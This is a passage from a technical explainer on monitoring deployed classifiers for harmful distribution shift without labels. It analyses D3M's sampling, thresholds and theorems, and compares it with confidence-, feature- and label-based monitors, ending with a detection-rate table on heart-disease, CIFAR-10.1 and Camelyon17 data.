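|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | survives | survives | dies | survives | dies | |
| Draw 1 | survives | survives | dies | **dies** | dies | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Draw 2 | survives | **dies** | dies | **dies** | dies | 2/5 = 0.4 |
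| Draw 3 | survives | survives | **survives** | survives | dies | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The value for this batch is the largest of the three rates, 0.4. Dev's label in draw 1 depended partly on chance. Suppose the sampled logits were 1.0 for survival and 0.6 for death. At a temperature of 1, they give probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the label can be "dies" even though the logits favour survival.

Nguyen and colleagues use $K = 5{,}000$ draws and $T = 1{,}000$ rounds in all their experiments, so the reference distribution $\Phi$ has 1,000 values. The draws take little compute because the feature extractor runs only once per batch. The experiments in *probly* use 100 draws per input, but they average them, and an average stabilizes with far fewer draws than a maximum.

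The largest of 5,000 rates is much higher than a typical one. In one experiment, the alarm thresholds at a 10% significance level were about 0.47 for the heart-disease data, 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 0.31 for Camelyon17. The base models get only about 24%, 30% and 6% of held-out inputs wrong, respectively.

A hypothetical batch of ten patients shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each draw has a 10% chance of disagreeing with the base model on each patient. The average disagreement rate is then 0.1, and only about one draw in 6,800 reaches 0.6. But the highest rate among 5,000 draws is at least 0.6 in 52% of such batches.

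The same arithmetic explains why $K$, $m$ and $\tau$ have to be identical in calibration and deployment. With 100 draws instead of 5,000, the maximum for these ten patients would usually be 0.3 or 0.4, so an operator who calibrated with 5,000 draws but used only 100 in deployment would hardly ever see an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest running at least 50 rounds. They found that the threshold varied noticeably between runs when they computed it from five reference values and stabilized with more. More rounds reduce sampling noise, but every batch comes from the same held-out set. If that set has only 200 patients and happens to contain unusually easy cases, even 1,000 rounds will reproduce the same bias. They therefore ask for a large held-out set.

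### Temperature

Uncertainty in the last layer alone produces little variety. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the sampled logits mostly favour the class that the base model already predicts, so taking the top class of each draw would give few disagreements. They add variety by picking the labels at random and dividing the logits by $\tau$.

A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged, and a higher one flattens the probabilities. If a sampled pair of logits gives survival a probability of 90% at $\tau=1$, the probability falls to 75% at $\tau=2$ and 55% at $\tau=10$, so the opposite label is drawn more often. At very high temperatures, every patient's label is close to a coin toss, so unfamiliar patients produce no more disagreement than familiar ones.

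Nguyen and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 20. On the CIFAR images, the true positive rate fell from nearly 1 at $\tau = 2$ to 0.34 at $\tau = 10$, even though disagreement rose overall. They recommend values between 1 and 5. They also warn that too high a temperature can make D3M flag every batch, shifted or not, but in this experiment the false positive rate stayed in roughly the same range.

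### Deployment, and the trouble with ties

After launch, the operator collects $m$ new inputs, runs them through the network and computes their maximum disagreement rate $\tilde\phi$ as in calibration. D3M raises an alarm if this rate is at or above the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $\Phi$.

If the threshold for batches of five patients is 0.6, the batch in the table above raises no alarm because its value is only 0.4. The test changes no parameters and needs only the new inputs, the network, the threshold and the settings.

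The rule does not hold the false positive rate at $\alpha$ for small batches. With $m = 10$, the disagreement rate can only be a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1, so many of the 1,000 reference values are equal and the threshold often falls within a large group of ties.

The ten patients with a 10% chance of disagreement are an extreme case. If every unshifted batch is like theirs, about 48% of the reference values are 0.5, 48% are 0.6, and 4% are 0.7 or more. The 90th percentile is 0.6, and D3M raises an alarm at that value or above. It therefore flags about 52% of unshifted batches, although the operator asked for 10%.

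Real batches mix easy and hard patients, which spreads out the reference values and makes the excess smaller. Larger batches also reduce the excess, since the steps are only 0.02 at $m=50$.

In the algorithm that D3M approximates, Nguyen and colleagues use a strict inequality instead, so a batch must exceed the threshold to raise an alarm. In the example, this would cut the false alarm rate to about 4% but miss more real failures. To get exactly 10%, the operator could always raise an alarm above 0.6 and raise one at random in 12% of the cases that equal 0.6, though a hospital might not want alarms that depend on chance.

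Nguyen and colleagues suggest measuring the false positive rate after calibration, on unshifted data not used for training or calibration. This simple check would reveal the problem before launch. If the rate is too high, they advise collecting more reference values or changing the settings. More reference values make the threshold less noisy, but they don't remove ties.

### A draw is not a classifier

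Nguyen and colleagues describe the $K$ draws as alternative hypotheses, meaning other classifiers that might have fitted the source data. Their formulas match this description only loosely. To get another classifier, one would sample a single set of last-layer weights and apply it to the whole batch. If those weights put more emphasis on age, the older patients would tend to change label together. D3M instead samples the logits and then the label separately for each patient, so the labels within a draw are independent of each other.

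This has a consequence that is easy to miss. At a temperature of 1, the chance that a random label is $y$, averaged over the sampled logits, is exactly the probability that the base model gives to $y$. So the chance of disagreement on a patient is

$$\Pr(\hat y_i\neq\bar y_i)=1-\max_y \mathbb P(y\mid x_i),$$

or one minus the base model's confidence in its own prediction. Two batches with the same list of confidences have the same chance of raising an alarm, whatever the patients are like and whatever other classifiers would predict for them. D3M used this temperature in the heart-disease, CIFAR and hospital-mortality experiments, and a temperature of 2 for Camelyon17.

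In these experiments, D3M monitors the base model's confidence. This can be useful, because confidence often falls when a model receives inputs it handles badly, and the special last layer may well make confidence a better guide to accuracy. But if the base model is wrong with high confidence on the new patients, D3M has no drop in confidence to detect. At other temperatures the link to confidence is less direct, because the result depends on the spread of the logits as well as on the final probabilities.

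### What takes the place of the source data

Detectron needs the source data to ensure that its dissenting classifiers still fit them. Nguyen and colleagues first describe an idealised algorithm that meets this requirement in advance. Before deployment, it finds every classifier in a family $\mathcal H$ that makes few errors on the source data:

$$\mathcal H_p=\{h\in\mathcal H:\ \mathrm{err}_P(h)\le\epsilon\}.$$

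In each calibration round, the monitor searches the set of classifiers $\mathcal H_p$ for the one that disagrees most with the base model and records the disagreement rate. It repeats the search on each deployment batch. Once $\mathcal H_p$ is known, the monitor no longer needs the source data.

This would be practical for a very simple family of models. Suppose a model predicts death whenever one blood reading is above a cutoff, and the source patients' readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that each unit contains 1% of them. The correct cutoff is 50, but the base model uses 52, so it is wrong about 2% of patients. The cutoffs that do at least as well are those from 48 to 52. The monitor can therefore store these two numbers instead of the training set, and it only has to count how many new patients have readings between them.

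For a neural network, the set $\mathcal H_p$ can't be listed or searched exactly. D3M therefore samples instead, in the hope that most draws correspond to classifiers inside the set. It uses the feature extractor and the means and variances of the last layer in place of the source data.

The experiments do not support this hope. In each of 1,000 rounds, Nguyen and colleagues took the draw that disagreed most and scored its labels on the training set. These labels were right for 65% of the heart-disease patients and 55% of the CIFAR images, compared with 76% and 70% for the base model on held-out data. They conclude that the draws most likely lie outside the set. But because D3M picks every label separately, the draw that disagrees most on the batch is no different from any other draw on the training set. The 65% is how often a label picked at random according to the model's probabilities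 is right.

They defend the method by arguing that the error is the same in calibration and deployment, like that of a "miscalibrated balance scale". On unshifted data, the excess disagreement raises both the reference values and the new value, so it does not add false alarms. They concede that it may also spread out the reference distribution and push the threshold towards 1, which would hide some real failures. The argument is reasonable, but it supports D3M as a calibrated statistic, no longer as a search for classifiers that fit the source data.

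### What the theorems cover

The guarantees apply to the idealised algorithm and assume two classes, a correct labelling rule in the family $\mathcal H$, labels without noise and no concept shift. The labelling rule gives each input a single correct answer, so two patients with identical records could not have different outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues name noisy labels as a limitation.

The theorems also use their own definition of a deteriorating shift. A shift counts as deteriorating if some classifier in $\mathcal H_p$ disagrees with the base model more often on the new data than on the source data. The largest such increase is

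$$\xi=\max_{h\in\mathcal H_p}\left\{\mathrm{dis}_Q(h,f)-\mathrm{dis}_P(h,f)\right\},$$

where $\mathrm{dis}$ is again the disagreement rate. Whether the base model actually makes more errors does not enter the definition.

If no classifier in the set disagrees more than before, the false positive rate is at most

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,O\!\left(e^{-n\epsilon_0^2+d}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\epsilon_0$ is a safety margin between the errors a classifier makes on the training sample and those it makes on the source population. The $O$ notation omits a constant. $d$ is the VC dimension of the family, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, for at least one placement of the points. The family of cutoffs on a single reading has a VC dimension of 1. It can label one patient either way, but with two patients it can't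 predict death for the one with the lower reading and survival for the other.

The extra term is tiny if $n\epsilon_0^2$ is much larger than $d$, and useless if it is smaller. With $d = 10$ and a margin of five percentage points, 10,000 training examples give a term of about $3\times10^{-7}$, ignoring the hidden constant. With 2,000 examples the term is 148, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

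The hospital-mortality data have about 900 features per patient. Even a linear classifier on them has a VC dimension of about 901 and would need more than 360,000 training patients before the exponent turned negative, but the model for the half-yearly tests was trained on 72,316. The network in the experiments is more flexible than a linear classifier. A network with a million parameters can have a VC dimension of a million or more, and would then need at least 400 million examples. A more accurate base model makes the problem worse, because the margin cannot exceed the base model's own error rate.

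For true positives, the theorem gives a batch size at which the idealised algorithm detects a shift with probability close to $1-\beta$, as long as the training set is large enough in the same sense:

$$m\approx C\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt\delta)^2\,\bigl(d_p+\ln(1/\beta)\bigr)}{(\xi-2\epsilon_f)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_f$ is the base model's error rate on source data, $d_p$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal H_p$, and $\delta$ is a ratio that depends on $d_p$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The theorem leaves the constant $C$ unspecified. The denominator matters most, because the difference in it shrinks as the base model's error rate rises. If $\xi$ is 0.20 and the base model errs on 2% of source inputs, the difference is 0.16. At an error rate of 5% it is 0.10, and the batch has to be about two and a half times as large as at 2%. At 10% it is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

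The heart-disease model misclassifies about 24% of held-out patients. For a model with that error rate, the theorem guarantees detection only when disagreement rises by more than 48 percentage points. D3M also detects smaller shifts in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

### When more data do not help

The idealised algorithm compares the largest disagreement on the new data with the largest on the source data. These maxima can come from different classifiers, so one classifier may disagree more on the new data than on the source data even when the maximum is lower on the new data.

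In the cutoff example, the base model's cutoff is 52, the correct one is 50, and the admissible ones run from 48 to 52. On source data, a cutoff of 48 disagrees most with the base model, differing on the 4% of patients with readings between 48 and 52. Now suppose that in the new population 3% of patients have readings between 50 and 52, and none have readings between 48 and 50. The base model is wrong about all of them, so its error rate has risen from 2% to 3%. But the largest possible disagreement between the base model and an admissible cutoff has fallen from 4% of patients to 3%. The monitor therefore raises no alarm, and larger batches make an alarm even less likely.

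For this regime, Nguyen and colleagues state that the true positive rate is of the order of $\alpha$, regardless of sample size. Raising $\alpha$ to catch more failures also allows more false alarms. They propose using a better base model instead. The largest disagreement on source data is at most $2\epsilon_f$, so a base model that makes almost no errors on source data leaves little disagreement there that could obscure a rise on the new data.

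The algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm when the model has improved. Suppose that 5% of the new patients have readings between 48 and 50, and none between 50 and 52. The base model is right about all the new patients, so its error rate has fallen from 2% to zero. However, the cutoff of 48 now disagrees with it on 5% of patients instead of 4%, so with large enough batches the algorithm raises an alarm. The theorem on false positives doesn't apply, because the definition counts this as a deteriorating shift.

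### Disagreement and error

To connect disagreement with real errors, Nguyen and colleagues offer a lemma. It assumes that the labelling rule is unchanged and that the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at most $\kappa$. This distance is the largest difference between the shares of $P$ and $Q$ that fall in any one group of inputs. The lemma states that a rise in disagreement is equivalent to a rise in errors if

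$$\mathrm{dis}_Q(f,h)-\mathrm{dis}_P(f,h)\ \ge\ 2(\kappa+\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the error rate of $h$ on source data.

The condition cannot be met. The inputs on which $f$ and $h$ differ are themselves a group of inputs. Its share can therefore rise by at most the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{dis}_Q(f,h)-\mathrm{dis}_P(f,h)\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ \le\ \kappa.$$

With $\kappa=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the lemma requires a gap of 0.5, but the gap can't be larger than 0.2. The two inequalities are compatible only if $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are both zero, in which case there is no shift to detect. The proof of the lemma relies on the upper bound on the gap, as does another result in the paper, $\xi=\mathrm{TV}-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is never negative and measures how far the classifiers in $\mathcal H_p$ fall short of the best possible separation of old from new inputs.

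The equivalence holds in only one direction. If the base model makes more errors on the new data, it disagrees more than before with the correct labelling rule, which is itself a classifier that fits the source data. Deterioration therefore always raises disagreement with at least one good classifier. But disagreement can also rise without deterioration, as it did for the model that improved.

With two classes, whenever two classifiers disagree on an input, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 15 of 50 patients, the base model may be wrong about all 15 or about none. In general,

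$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f)\ \ge\ \mathrm{dis}_Q(f,h)-\mathrm{err}_Q(h),$$

so disagreement proves that the base model is failing only if the other classifier is known to be accurate on the new data. Finding that out takes labels. The detection rates that D3M achieves in experiments don't depend on the lemma, but they are the only evidence that its alarms go with errors.

### Which models can carry it

D3M needs labelled source data once, to train its last layer. Developers who plan for this from the start lose little accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compared this layer with an ordinary one on held-out data. Accuracy was 76% with D3M's layer and 77% with the ordinary one for heart disease, 70% and 72% for CIFAR-10, and 94% with both for Camelyon17.

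Adding D3M to a model already in use is harder. If the model is a neural network and its owners still have the source data, they can keep the feature extractor and train only a new last layer. The settings Nguyen and colleagues list for Camelyon17 are similar, with a frozen extractor from a network trained on other photographs. But the new layer makes the predictions as well as supplying the draws, so it slightly changes the base model, and a hospital would have to validate the model again. A hospital that bought a finished model and never had its training data can't train the new layer.

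Some models don't have a suitable last layer. Boosted trees have no feature extractor that gradient descent can train. Language models can supply features for a text classifier, but Nguyen and colleagues note that D3M does not work when the classifier is a prompt, with instructions and examples in place of a trained output layer.

At a temperature of 1, the disagreement rates in the formulas depend only on the base model's probabilities. This suggests that an operator could compute the same kind of statistic from any classifier that outputs probabilities, without a Bayesian layer or source data. This monitor would differ from the published one, and its usefulness would depend on whether those probabilities fall when the model starts to fail. Ordinary networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, a weakness that the Bayesian layer is meant to reduce.

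## Methods that fall between the two

Well before D3M, researchers built monitors that use only a model's ordinary outputs. These monitors train nothing after deployment, but many compare the new outputs with numbers from the source data, which may be a list of 100,000 or just one. Another method keeps almost nothing from the source data but trains a new model for each test.

### Comparing predictions with earlier predictions

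*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays in August. It predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients for months, then for 5% in January. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed. The paper's test, black-box shift detection, compares the model's predictions on new inputs with its predictions on source inputs, and does not compare the inputs themselves.

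The test assumes label shift, meaning that only the proportions of sick and healthy patients may change. It also requires that every class that occurs after deployment occur in the source data, and that the confusion matrix, which tabulates the model's predictions against the true classes, be invertible. With two classes, this only means that the model predicts death at different rates for patients who die and patients who survive. Lipton and colleagues prove that under these conditions the mix of true labels has changed if and only if the mix of predictions has.

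The confusion matrix can also be used to estimate the new mix of outcomes. In the earlier blood-test example, the model predicted death for 80% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived. After deployment, it predicted death for half of all patients. If a share $d$ of the new patients die, then $0.8d + 0.2(1-d) = 0.5$, so $d = 0.5$, as in the label-shift version of that example. Four stored numbers are enough for this estimate, provided the change is label shift. The covariate-shift version gives the same predictions but a higher error rate. The test raises an alarm in both cases because it detects a change in the mix of predictions, not a rise in errors.

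Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried a "hard" and a "soft" version. The hard version only counts predicted classes. Suppose the base model predicts death for 100 of 1,000 held-out patients and for 10 of 50 new ones. If the underlying rate were the same in both groups, we would expect about 5.2 predicted deaths among the 50. The chi-squared statistic squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. Here it is 5.1, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The operator needs only two numbers from the source data, the 900 predicted survivals and the 100 predicted deaths.

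The soft version uses the full list of class probabilities. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. With ten classes, the method raises an alarm if any class is significant at 0.5%, which keeps the overall level at 5%. For 10,000 held-out photographs, the operator has to store 100,000 probabilities, but not the photographs themselves.

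In experiments on two image datasets, tests on classifier outputs detected shifts best, even when the change wasn't label shift. Rabanser and colleagues warn that many different inputs produce the same output, so it is easy to construct a shift that these tests miss. They expect such shifts to be rare unless someone is attacking the system.

The stored list can be much shorter. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) criticize the usual tests for processing the whole source sample every time. Their detector computes a fixed number of confidence thresholds in advance, each with a bound on the share of unshifted inputs above it. For example, the bound might be that at least 88% of unshifted inputs have a confidence above 0.7. After deployment, the detector only counts how many new inputs pass each threshold, and systematic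 shortfalls indicate a shift. In their comparison, this cut computing time by five orders of magnitude. The detector relies on the shift lowering the model's confidence, as D3M does at a temperature of 1.

### Means and covariances

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, work with the network's features instead of its outputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features $z$ lie from the mean $\mu_k$ of class $k$, relative to the spread $\Sigma$ within the classes:

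$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

If a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away, so its distance is 3² = 9. An input is unfamiliar if it is far from every class.

The distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, and most directions may carry no useful information. Ren and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, and showed it photographs from CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar photographs stood out in 120 directions, and the remaining directions mostly drowned out the difference. The fix is to subtract the distance to one bell curve fitted to all the training data together:

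$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

Directions that don't separate the classes contribute about equally to both terms, so they cancel. The chance that a random unfamiliar photograph scored as less familiar than a random familiar one rose from 75% to 81%.

For a network with 512 features and ten classes, this relative Mahalanobis distance requires storing eleven means and two covariance matrices, or about 268,000 numbers, however large the training set was. None of these numbers is an individual example, though such statistics can still raise privacy questions. Each score applies to a single input. To test a batch, Ginsberg and colleagues use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare its scores with those of held-out inputs, which also requires storing one score per held-out input.

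The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve, with the same covariance for all classes. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such assumptions often fail on other datasets, and that the correlations are hard to estimate when there are many features. The subtraction also doesn't always help. With a large vision model that Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%. Both distances measure how unfamiliar an input is, but a model may still be accurate on unfamiliar patients.

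*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses feature attributions from the training data as its reference. A feature attribution is the amount by which one input, such as a patient's age, raised or lowered a prediction. The monitor compares these attributions with those on new data, so a change in a measurement that the model ignores should have little effect on the comparison. This brings the test closer to the model's behaviour, but it requires the training attributions or a summary of them, and attributions can change even when the prediction is still correct.

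### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the practical method by Garg and colleagues, needs just one number after deployment. The developers run the base model on labelled held-out data and choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of inputs with a confidence score $s(x)$ below $t$ equals the model's error rate. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate:

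$$\Pr_P[s(x)<t]=\mathrm{err}_P(f),\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_Q(f)=\Pr_Q[s(x)<t].$$

The score can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy. Suppose the model is right about eight of ten held-out patients, and its confidences are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58. A threshold of 0.70 works because two patients fall below it, the same as the number of errors. Those two patients needn't be the ones the model got wrong. If five of the next ten patients have a confidence below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 50%.

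ATC works if the old threshold still separates the right number of cases on the new data. Some threshold always would, but it may not be the old one. Garg and colleagues found that the old threshold transferred well across many image and language datasets, giving estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

An alarm based on estimated accuracy has to allow for chance. If a mortality model is right about 96% of patients, an average of two patients in an unshifted batch of 50 fall below the threshold. In about 5% of such batches, five or more fall below it by chance, and the estimated accuracy is then 90% or less. A hospital that tests weekly and raises an alarm at 90% should therefore expect two or three false alarms a year.

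### Scores that move with accuracy

Some methods don't try to estimate accuracy directly. They compute a score that should be high when accuracy is high.

Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* that a failing classifier often puts most inputs into a few classes, so they measure both how confident the predictions are and how evenly those predictions are spread over the classes. They write the probabilities as a matrix $\mathbf{P}$, with one row for each of $m$ inputs and one column for each of $N$ classes, and take its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Dividing by $\sqrt{\min(m,N)\,m}$ gives a score of at most 1.

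For example, a model might sort four inputs into two classes. If it is certain about every input and assigns two to each class, the score is 1. If it is certain that all four belong to the same class, the score is 0.71. If it gives each class 50% for every input, the score is 0.5.

Across 95 artificially corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs, the score followed accuracy closely. Its average $R^2$ over six models was 0.979, compared with 0.924 for ATC. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean a perfect straight line on rescaled axes. On bird photographs the difference was sometimes much larger. For one network, $R^2$ was 0.987 for the score and 0.351 for ATC.

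These datasets have many classes of similar size, unlike hospital mortality data. Suppose a model predicts with certainty, and correctly, that 48 of 50 patients will survive and two will die. Its score is 0.83. If ten of the next 50 die and the model is again certain and correct, the score rises to 0.95 even though accuracy hasn't changed. Deng and colleagues report that the score still works with moderately uneven classes, and they study a variant for severe imbalance.

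Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, focus on overconfidence. Their score, MaNo, turns each input's logits into probabilities $p_{ik}$ and averages their fourth powers:

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_{ik}^4\right)^{1/4}.$$

With two classes, the score ranges from 0.5 when the model is undecided about every input to 0.84 when it is always certain. Unlike the nuclear norm, the score doesn't depend on whether all the inputs end up in the same class.

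Softmax exaggerates errors in the logits because it uses exponentials. If the predictions on a batch are close to uniform overall, MaNo replaces $e^z$ with $1+z+z^2/2$. Logits of 4 and 0 then give a probability of 93% instead of 98%. The score needs no source data, but it assumes that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs, so that a prediction far from a boundary is more likely to be right. It also assumes that errors in the logits don't change the ranking of the classes much.

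Even if a score correlates strongly with accuracy, an operator can't tell from the correlation alone when a drop in the score is serious. Suppose the score falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Accuracy may have fallen from 95% to 93%, or from 95% to 60%, and the relationship could be perfectly linear in either case. To find the slope, the developers would need labelled data from several shifted populations, which they seldom have before launch. Garg and colleagues also show that a relationship learned from some shifts can fail to hold under another.

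An alarm needs less, because developers can set its threshold from a reference distribution of scores on unshifted batches. They need held-out inputs once to do this, but no labels, and afterwards they keep only the threshold. So even a score computed without source data requires some source data to set the alarm threshold. Crossing the threshold shows that a batch is unusual, but not how much accuracy has fallen.

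*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) monitors object detectors, which draw boxes around things such as cars. The method alters the lighting or weather in a photograph several times and measures how much the boxes overlap from one version to the next. It uses only forward passes and no source data. It assumes that stable boxes are correct, so a detector that draws the same wrong box every time gets a high score.

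One method uses a score to choose the better of two detectors for each image, and abstains when their scores are close. It uses labelled images to set the threshold for abstaining. With a strict threshold, its choice matched the label-based choice 95% of the time, but it made a choice on only 36% of the images where the labels showed a clear winner. With a looser threshold, it made a choice on 67% of those images and matched 75% of the time.

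### Training without source data

*Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2023) trains a working copy of the base model for each new dataset without any source examples. It trains the copy to label the new inputs correctly, whereas Detectron trains its copies to disagree with the base model. The copy's disagreement rate with the base model is then an estimate of the base model's error rate.

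The copy starts from the base model. Its last layer stays fixed, which preserves what that layer learned from the source data, and gradient updates change only the feature extractor. The training objective rewards confident predictions and an even spread over the classes. Training also uses pseudo-labels, which are guesses that stand in for true labels. To produce them, the copy averages the features of the inputs it assigns to each class, then gives each photograph the label of the class with the closest average. It learns to give the same label to a distorted version of that photograph.

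If $h$ is the adapted copy, the earlier lower bound on the base model's error rate, disagreement minus the error rate of $h$, has a matching upper bound:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f)\ \le\ \mathrm{dis}_Q(f,h)+\mathrm{err}_Q(h).$$

If the base model and its adapted copy disagree on 30% of inputs and the copy is wrong on 5%, the base model is wrong on 25% to 35%. The disagreement rate is therefore a reliable estimate of the base model's error only if the adaptation succeeds.

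Adaptation doesn't always improve a model. When Lee and colleagues adapted a model from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, their procedure raised its accuracy from 47.8% to 83.5%, but a closely related one, SHOT-IM, lowered it to 11.0%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Disagreement with a copy that poor is not useful evidence about the base model. The preference for predictions spread evenly across classes is also a risk when only 4% of patients die, although Lee and colleagues report good results with uneven classes too.

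Because even a good copy makes mistakes, the method also perturbs each photograph slightly in the direction that most changes the copy's prediction, then counts disagreements on the perturbed photographs. The perturbation is larger for photographs with uncertain predictions, and its size also depends on how much the colours vary in the new photographs compared with the source data. The method therefore does use three numbers from the source data, the standard deviations of red, green and blue, which developers usually publish with a model's preprocessing settings.

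Over 63 combinations of source and new data, the source-free method's estimates were wrong by an average of 3.3 percentage points, the same as the best of five rival methods, which trains with source data. The source-free method did much better on digits (2.2 points against 11.3) and worse on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs (3.3 against 1.9). Skipping the adaptation raised the average error by 3 points on the two groups of datasets where Lee and colleagues tested this.

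### Buying a few labels

The methods so far all depend on an assumption about the shift that unlabelled data can't confirm. A small supply of labels can replace that assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many artificial ones from a second model.

At each step, the base model $f$ makes predictions for $n$ labelled and $M$ unlabelled inputs. The second model supplies an artificial label $\tilde y$ for all of them. With a loss $\ell$ that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

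$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\ell(f(x),\tilde y)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)-\eta\,\ell(f(x),\tilde y)\bigr].$$

Suppose $\eta=1$ and the base model's predictions differ from the artificial labels for 12% of 1,000 unlabelled patients. Among 50 labelled patients, nine predictions are wrong (18%), but only seven differ from the artificial labels (14%). The artificial labels therefore understate the error rate by about four percentage points. Adding this to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

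The second model's mistakes cancel on average, however bad the model is, because the estimate adds them once and subtracts them once. A bad model only makes the estimate noisier. The monitor sets $\eta$ from earlier data and can lower it when the model is bad. At $\eta=0$, it uses only the true labels.

The labelled patients must be a random sample of current patients. Early outcomes are skewed towards deaths, so a hospital would have to pick patients at random and wait two weeks for all their outcomes.

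The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment. It keeps an upper bound $U_0$ on the original error rate, computed from labelled source data, and computes a lower bound $L_t$ on the average up to step $t$. It raises an alarm when $L_t > U_0+\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in error rate that the operator will tolerate. If the true average never exceeds the original rate by more than this tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a level the operator chooses.

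This is a much stronger guarantee than a 10% false positive rate for each batch. It covers harmless shifts, which a reference distribution of unshifted batches does not. It also holds when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, as in the vaccination example. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with the label-free monitors of Amoukou and colleagues (2024) and Schirmer and colleagues (2025), which also test continuously. The guarantees of those label-free monitors depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about the base model's calibration or the error rates of the model that fills in the missing labels.

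The labels also shortened the delay in detection, but it remained long. In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the operator accepted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor with the true labels alone at about step 800, while Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method raised none during the test. If one labelled case arrived each day, the combined monitor's delay of about 160 steps would last more than five months.

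*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) describes a monitor that, like D3M, can run without source examples or gradient updates. It does need people to label inputs while it runs, and labeling inputs at random finds few errors when the model is usually right. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, 100 random labels reveal about one mistake. The method therefore divides the inputs into groups, samples likely errors more often and reweights the results to keep the performance estimate unbiased.

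A simplified example shows the benefit of grouping. Of 10,000 predictions, 1,000 are uncertain and 9,000 confident, and staff label 50 from each group. If they find four mistakes among the uncertain ones and none among the confident ones, the estimated error rate is 8% for the uncertain group and 0.8% overall. Marsigli proves that, under mild conditions, combining groups with targeted sampling gives a smaller average squared error than either technique alone. The gain can shrink if the guess about where the errors lie is badly wrong.

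## How well each kind detects failures

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three datasets in which the base model clearly gets worse, and Nguyen and colleagues later tested D3M on the same three. In each, the base model learns from one part of the data, and the deployment batches come from another:

- **UCI Heart Disease** has nine measurements per patient, such as age and cholesterol, for predicting heart disease. The source patients are from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new ones are from Switzerland and Long Beach, California.
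- **CIFAR-10.1** is the later collection of photographs that resembles CIFAR-10. The two look almost the same to a person.
- **Camelyon17** has tissue images for spotting cancer. The source images come from three hospitals, and the new ones come from another hospital, whose equipment gives visibly higher contrast.

The table gives the share of shifted batches that raised an alarm. It includes both variants of Detectron, one based on the disagreement rate and one on entropy.

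| Dataset | $m$ | D3M (10% level) | Detectron, disagreement (5% level) | Detectron, entropy (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease | 10 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
| | 20 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| | 50 | 0.69 ± 0.33 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.05 |
| | 20 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
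| | 50 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| | 20 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
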